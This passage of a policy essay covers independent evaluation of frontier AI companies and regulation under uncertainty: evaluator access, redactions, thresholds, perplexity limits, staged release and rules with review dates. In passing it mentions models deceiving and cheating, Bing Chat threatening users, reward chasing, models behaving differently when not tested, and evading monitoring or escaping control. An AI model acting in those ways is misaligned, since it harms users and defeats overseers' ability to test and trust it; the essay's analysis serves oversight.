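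In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers could not have found this difference from the public version alone.

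Companies do not always redact so heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment was about how a company makes progress, which is much closer to what its competitors want to know. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Sharing both is useful whatever the subject, because the reviewer can tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

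### Whether companies act on the findings

Access does little to reduce harm if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of companies' responses. It collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about advanced models. It classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they could indicate a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

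They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because a company may fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention, or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Outsiders can't tell how many they actually fixed.

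Access agreements could close this gap with little extra work. The company could promise to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, and the evaluator could then repeat the test and report publicly whether the problem remained. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in sectors such as medicines and transport.

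### Legal protection and statutory powers

A company can close the accounts of researchers who test its product without an agreement, and the researchers may also fear a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who test in good faith if they follow rules such as not touching users' data and reporting dangerous flaws responsibly. This makes it easier to publish findings about a product that is already available, but it does not give researchers access to internal records, and the company may still decide who counts as acting in good faith.

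Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules. With some exceptions, they also agree to give evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

Laws can require companies to disclose evidence whether or not they want to cooperate, although most current duties benefit governments more than researchers:

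| | What companies disclose | Who can look further | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments for new models, and the role of outside evaluators | State bodies; researchers get no right of access | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
| EU AI Act | A public summary of training data; technical documents and test results on request | The AI Office, which can demand access to a model and appoint experts | Little from the AI Office, which must itself protect trade secrets |
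| US federal practice | Mainly what companies volunteer | Agencies and evaluators that companies agree to work with | Whatever the agreement allows |

California's law places the most extensive requirements on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with the most computing power. These developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Testers of public products can't obtain this evidence. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Those bodies will need skilled staff as well as legal authority.

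If a company's documents are not enough, the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the company's model, with access that can extend to source code. The act gives academics no equivalent right. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it covers a chatbot only if the service qualifies as one of these.

At the federal level in the United States, access depends largely on pledges. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The government's testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. States have gone further, and MINT Research describes access for auditors as becoming a legal obligation. It also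 notes that AVERI endorsed the bill that became Illinois's SB 315.

### The UK committee's proposal

Britain has a well-funded testing institute but no law that obliges companies to give it access to their models. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to change this in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the ten weaknesses that the committee found. They include the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and of mandatory incident reporting.

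The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply technical evidence.

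These powers would apply during development, so evaluators could see problems that a company might fix or hide before release. The committee also wants whistleblower protections, after former employees described contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. Staff may know about tests a company never ran, which an evaluator who sees only the documents could miss.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluations. Under the committee's plan, a company could no longer avoid an evaluation by declining such an offer.

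### Cost, security and independence

Opponents of wider access can point to its cost. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks (2.5 × 11), or roughly half a person-year, not counting Anthropic's staff time. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, METR's time would cost a little over $200,000. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a small one might not, which is a reason to apply the heaviest duties only to developers with high revenue, as California does.

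A small team may also miss too much. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. Six people can't read everything, but they can check random samples. If they check 60 incident files at random from a complete list of 3,000 and find no serious omission, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of files with one. This bound doesn't hold if the company picks the files or leaves some off the list.

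Recent attacks on METR lend some support to the security objection. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it has increased its spending on security. If a company's most sensitive material had stayed on the company's own equipment, that material would have been safe from both attacks, although this arrangement wouldn't stop a dishonest evaluator.

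Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but uses access and computing credit from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, who may worry that harsh criticism will end the relationship. But after METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey, Anthropic gave METR deeper access that summer. This is only one case, and it is not evidence about evaluators whom companies never invited. A regulator could choose the evaluators instead, and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

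Even a fully independent evaluator can be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can apply established standards, but AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. Other researchers can find evaluators' mistakes only if they see the evidence, so agreements could set an expiry date for each redaction. A training method that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in 18 months. Once the redaction expired, researchers could check whether the evidence had supported the evaluator's conclusion.

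## Deciding before the evidence is complete

Even with full access to a company's records, a regulator might need two years to find out whether a chatbot harms teenagers. During that time, the regulator has to either restrict the chatbot or leave it alone, and either choice could be a serious mistake. People who write about this evidence dilemma mostly favour one of three responses: waiting until someone demonstrates harm, acting once severe harm is plausible, or first requiring companies to produce the missing evidence.

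### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) notes that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. A rule to prevent suffocation would have made trains more expensive without saving anyone.

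Early rules can also be too vague to enforce. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. Lorica would rather apply existing laws within each industry. The economist Tyler Cowen would keep AI lightly regulated for now because he worries that the first rules may be followed by excessive ones. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) notes that Cowen offered no data for this forecast. Not all critics of heavy regulation oppose new laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light rules that deal with core concerns.

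*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want more evidence before governments act, but disagrees with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of catastrophic risk. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

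The usual reply is that waiting is also a decision, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Transformer, a publication about AI, argued in 2024 that if lawmakers start legislating only when a model crosses a danger line, and then need another 24 months, they may be too late.

Demands for proof can also benefit people who profit from delay. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to put off regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the people asking are wrong about AI.

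Some of the evidence has since arrived, but safeguards have not kept up. In Transformer's February 2026 interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year, and that researchers now had early signs of models deceiving and cheating. He also said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

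### The case for acting early

A good safety record can be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. At 95% confidence, nine successes in nine independent attempts rule out only failure rates above about 28% (1 − 0.05^(1/9)).

Delay can also make a problem much harder to fix. For example, developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), detailed information about a complex system's risks may arrive only after intervention has become more expensive or less effective. Waiting can then cost many times more than acting early.

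Many harms are plausible, and acting early on all of them can cost more than it saves. Suppose a government identifies 20, spends $10 million on preventing each, and only one turns out to be real. If that harm could have caused a loss of $100 million, the government has spent $200 million to save at most $100 million. Supporters of early action therefore need a way to choose between risks, and climate economics suggests one. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when knowledge grows quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and an irreversible change could come soon.

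By that standard, different AI risks call for different responses. Laboratory studies of biological misuse take longer than developers need to release a better model, and a pandemic would be irreversible. Effects on wages seem to develop more slowly, and a government can compensate some of the people who lose out.

### Requiring companies to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a poor basis for deciding which risks to ignore, because several biases shape it:

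- **Selective disclosure.** In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- **Ease of measurement.** Researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but not the subtler associations that remain after developers train those statements away.
- **Precedent.** Harms that have never happened leave no data.
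- **Who does the research.** Western researchers often study fairness in terms of race and gender, and may overlook caste and religious conflict in India.
- **Researchers' values.** A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethics.
- **Industry money.** Most computer science faculty in one study had worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

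Because of these biases, a lack of published evidence about a harm is weak evidence that the harm is absent. The biases don't all make AI look safer, since dramatic failures also attract attention.

The remedy that Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, just as food law bans certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers work, just as food law requires nutrition labels. Ignorance about risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would reduce the ignorance. Their 15 objectives are all of the second kind:

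| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | 1. Government institutes that study AI risks |
| Documentation | 2. Registration of advanced models; 3. Intended uses and basic facts; 4. Internal risk assessments; 5. Independent risk assessments; 6. Plans to reduce risks; 7. Monitoring after release; 8. Security measures; 9. Computing power used; 10. Shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | 11. Access to the documents, with redactions for the public; 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
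| Tracing and reporting | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 14. Protection for whistleblowers; 15. Incident reports |

By one count, the European Union fully met nine of these objectives as of February 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each met one, by having an institute. California and other US states have since added disclosure requirements.

Documentation has to be compulsory because companies have a reason to avoid it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help someone sue the company. If every developer must record known dangers, and courts can compare the records, a company that keeps poor records also takes a legal risk.

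Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues called the article's milestones for research and policy too vague, and objected that it did not disclose five authors' ties to industry. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations.

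In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues proposed more specific ways for policy to help produce evidence faster. They want governments to encourage outside testing before release, and they want testers to disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had. Companies would tell the public more about their safety practices, because journalists and academics often find harms before governments do. Governments would also monitor harms after release and protect researchers who test models in good faith.

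The two groups still disagree about whom the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, at least until governments can evaluate risks well. They argue that if a threshold catches a harmless model by mistake, its developer only has to do some extra paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on these measures alone.

Better evidence also won't settle policy if experts can't agree on what it means. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds no established process for forming that consensus and proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, create one. The process would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which expresses uncertainty in standard terms and records dissent. The panel has published six main reports in 37 years, so an AI version would have to work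 much faster.

Critics say that the 15 objectives would burden developers and lead to overregulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for those companies but not for a start-up with ten employees, so the size threshold matters. On overregulation, they reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. That doesn't fully answer Cowen, who expects rules to become excessive, because they could do so regardless of the evidence.

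The proposal is also limited because most of its 15 objectives produce documents about models, which won't show whether teenagers are lonelier or firms hire fewer graduates. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, which would come closer to showing such effects.

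### What waiting for a study is worth

Suppose a new AI product has a 20% chance of causing a serious harm, with a total loss of $100 million. A safeguard costs $10 million and prevents 70% of any loss that has not yet happened. A $1 million study would show for certain whether the product causes the harm.

| Choice | Calculation, in $ million | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
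| Act now | 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 | 16 |
| Study first; a quarter of the loss falls during the wait | 1 + 0.2 × (25 + 10 + 0.3 × 75) | 12.5 |
| Study first; half of the loss falls during the wait | 1 + 0.2 × (50 + 10 + 0.3 × 50) | 16 |
| Study first; three quarters of the loss falls during the wait | 1 + 0.2 × (75 + 10 + 0.3 × 25) | 19.5 |

The study can save money because there is an 80% chance that it will show the safeguard is unnecessary. The regulator has to weigh that saving against the loss that occurs before the results arrive. With these numbers, studying first is cheaper than acting now only if less than half of the loss occurs during the wait.

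People can agree to study first without agreeing that the chance of harm is 20%. If a quarter of the loss occurs during the wait, studying first has the best average outcome for anyone who puts that chance between about 2% and 33%. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because people only need to agree on a rough range. But the range narrows to between 4% and 20% if half of the loss occurs during the wait, and almost vanishes if three quarters does. A slow study is therefore much less useful to people who disagree about the chance of harm.

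### What the example leaves out

Real studies often fail to settle the question, as the biology trials did. Suppose a quarter of the loss occurs during the wait and the study has a 50% chance of being inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the regulator's best choice is to buy the safeguard anyway, at an average total cost of $20.5 million. Studying first then costs $16.5 million on average (half of $12.5 million plus half of $20.5 million), slightly more than acting now.

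The example also assumes that the safeguard works as well later as it does today. If it prevented only 20% of the remaining loss after the wait, because people had already downloaded the model, studying first would cost $20 million, the same as never acting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models firms' decisions about adopting AI, notes that the option to wait has value only if one can still act later and the possible loss is bounded. The option therefore has no value for a regulator that lacks the legal power to act on a study's findings.

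An average loss doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A 2% chance of losing $1 billion has the same average loss as a 20% chance of losing $100 million, but a society might reasonably pay more to avoid the larger loss, especially if it involves deaths. A safeguard can also cause irreversible losses, for example if it leads a developer to abandon a medical product.

Finally, acting can change what people learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning about a technology's effects. People can learn by doing, which means using more of the technology, or by waiting, as the effects become clearer with time. A ban stops learning by doing, while rapid expansion leaves no time for learning by waiting.

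### Commitments triggered by thresholds

An if-then commitment states in advance what a developer will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a promise to add security, access controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons capable of mass casualties. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when a model will reach that level.

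Anthropic's experience shows how this can go wrong. In September 2023 it adopted a policy that tied stricter safeguards to capability levels and included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). When it revised the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) said the levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

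Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also includes goals that Anthropic will grade publicly but does not treat as hard commitments.

A commitment should therefore specify what happens when the result is unclear, because that default can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if its model raises novices' success at a dangerous task by 20 percentage points. In a trial with 75 people in each group, 35% succeed with AI and 20% without. The difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29. Because the interval includes 20, the trial doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. The company must add the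 safeguards if the commitment requires them unless the model is shown to be below the threshold, but not if it requires them only once the model is shown to have crossed it.

Competition worsens the effects of poor measurement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that when outsiders can't compare or audit companies' thresholds, one company can set a weaker threshold while claiming to be as careful as the rest, which pressures the others to match it. Governments have no agreed alternative. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no universally accepted set of thresholds and recommends combining capability tests with analysis of threats and impacts.

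Using several triggers catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. If each of three independent triggers catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, about 97% of dangerous models and 27% of harmless ones will set off at least one trigger.

### Computing power and perplexity as triggers

Because capability is hard to measure, regulators have used simpler quantities, such as the number of calculations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, so the US threshold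 would have missed them. Missing such models could leave a government unaware of some of the most capable systems, whereas Casper and colleagues consider the drawbacks of the opposite mistake, wrongly including a model.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper suggests tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

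The main problem is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well, which can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which IT之家 reports:

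| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity misses advances outside the first stage of training.

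It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at a fixed perplexity, open-weight models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could slow progress by about half at most.

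Developers may also reach a limit much sooner than its designers expect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would have had more than two years to prepare for a limit 0.05 below the current level at the old rate, but have about four months at the new one.

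In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values perplexity as a research tool but thinks a limit needs other measures too. According to IT之家, his suggestions include tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies. Comparing perplexity figures across companies is also hard but possible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports that Microsoft measured one of its models on OpenAI's own test data.

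### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a theoretical argument for this kind of rule. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology, may care too little about harm to others, and cannot undo an expansion. Under these assumptions, the regulator can best protect against the worst case with an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns.

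The cap works even though the regulator doesn't know everything the company knows. A company with private reasons to go more slowly can do so, which preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway through, which makes the policy more credible. But the analysis assumes that the regulator can observe how far the technology has expanded, which may not be possible with open-weight models or models that a company uses only internally.

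Staged release fails when the early stages can't reveal the harm. If 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, there could still be up to 300 incidents among the next million users, by the rule of three. The real number could be even higher, because early users are often professionals who have agreed to follow rules. Fixed waiting periods can also be too short to reveal a harm. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). That might be long enough to find a security flaw, but not to find out whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

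### Rules with review dates

A regulator can also introduce a safeguard immediately, run the study, and remove the safeguard if the harm turns out not to be real. In the earlier example, suppose the safeguard's $10 million cost builds up at the same pace as the loss. If the study ends after a quarter of that period, the average cost is $11 million (1 + 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 40), compared with $12.5 million for studying first and $16 million for a permanent safeguard. If the study takes half or three quarters of the period, the average rises to $13 million or $15 million, which is still lower than for either alternative.

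The advantage of starting with the safeguard depends on being able to stop paying for it. If half of the $10 million went on new software at the start, the average cost would rise from $11 million to $14 million, and studying first would be cheaper. The safeguard can also make harm harder to detect, because it prevents some of the harm that a study would look for. If the study missed a real harm 30% of the time and the regulator then removed the safeguard, the average cost would rise from $11 million to $13.7 million.

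If the evidence is still unclear when a rule comes up for review, the default determines whether the rule expires or continues. Automatic expiry may leave people unprotected because a study ran late, while automatic renewal may keep a rule in place after it has served its purpose, as Cowen fears. Whoever writes the rule can reduce both risks by specifying in advance which study to use, what result would end the rule, and a short extension in case the result is late.

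Recent pauses have been less precise. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay has a review date, but the company will judge its own progress. The US government's restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June were also reversible. Officials lifted them within weeks through informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), which cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and stable than law.

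The best time for a pause is uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a fixed period of safety research that could come now or later. Research now protects people for longer, but research on stronger models may teach more and go out of date more slowly. Postponing the research is better only if those gains outweigh the danger people face in the meantime.

### Preparing for several outcomes

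Some measures are worth taking whatever the evidence eventually shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that experts may keep disagreeing about AI's future until events settle the matter, so decision-makers should prioritize investments useful in many scenarios. Bommasani and colleagues suggest fixing weak software and strengthening checks by companies that sell biological materials. Both measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

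This approach depends least on a trigger, so it suffers least from poor measurement. If the 20% chance of harm in the example were really 2%, the safeguard would prevent an average loss of only $1.4 million, far less than its $10 million cost. But if it also prevented $9 million of losses unrelated to AI, it would still be worth the cost.

Preparation can fail in other ways. A government that divides its budget among ten scenarios may be ready for none of them, and some preparations take too long to finish before the harm occurs. Emergency plans also need a trigger. A hospital can stock protective equipment without knowing whether AI will make a pandemic more likely, but someone still has to decide when an unusual cluster of infections is serious enough to use the equipment.
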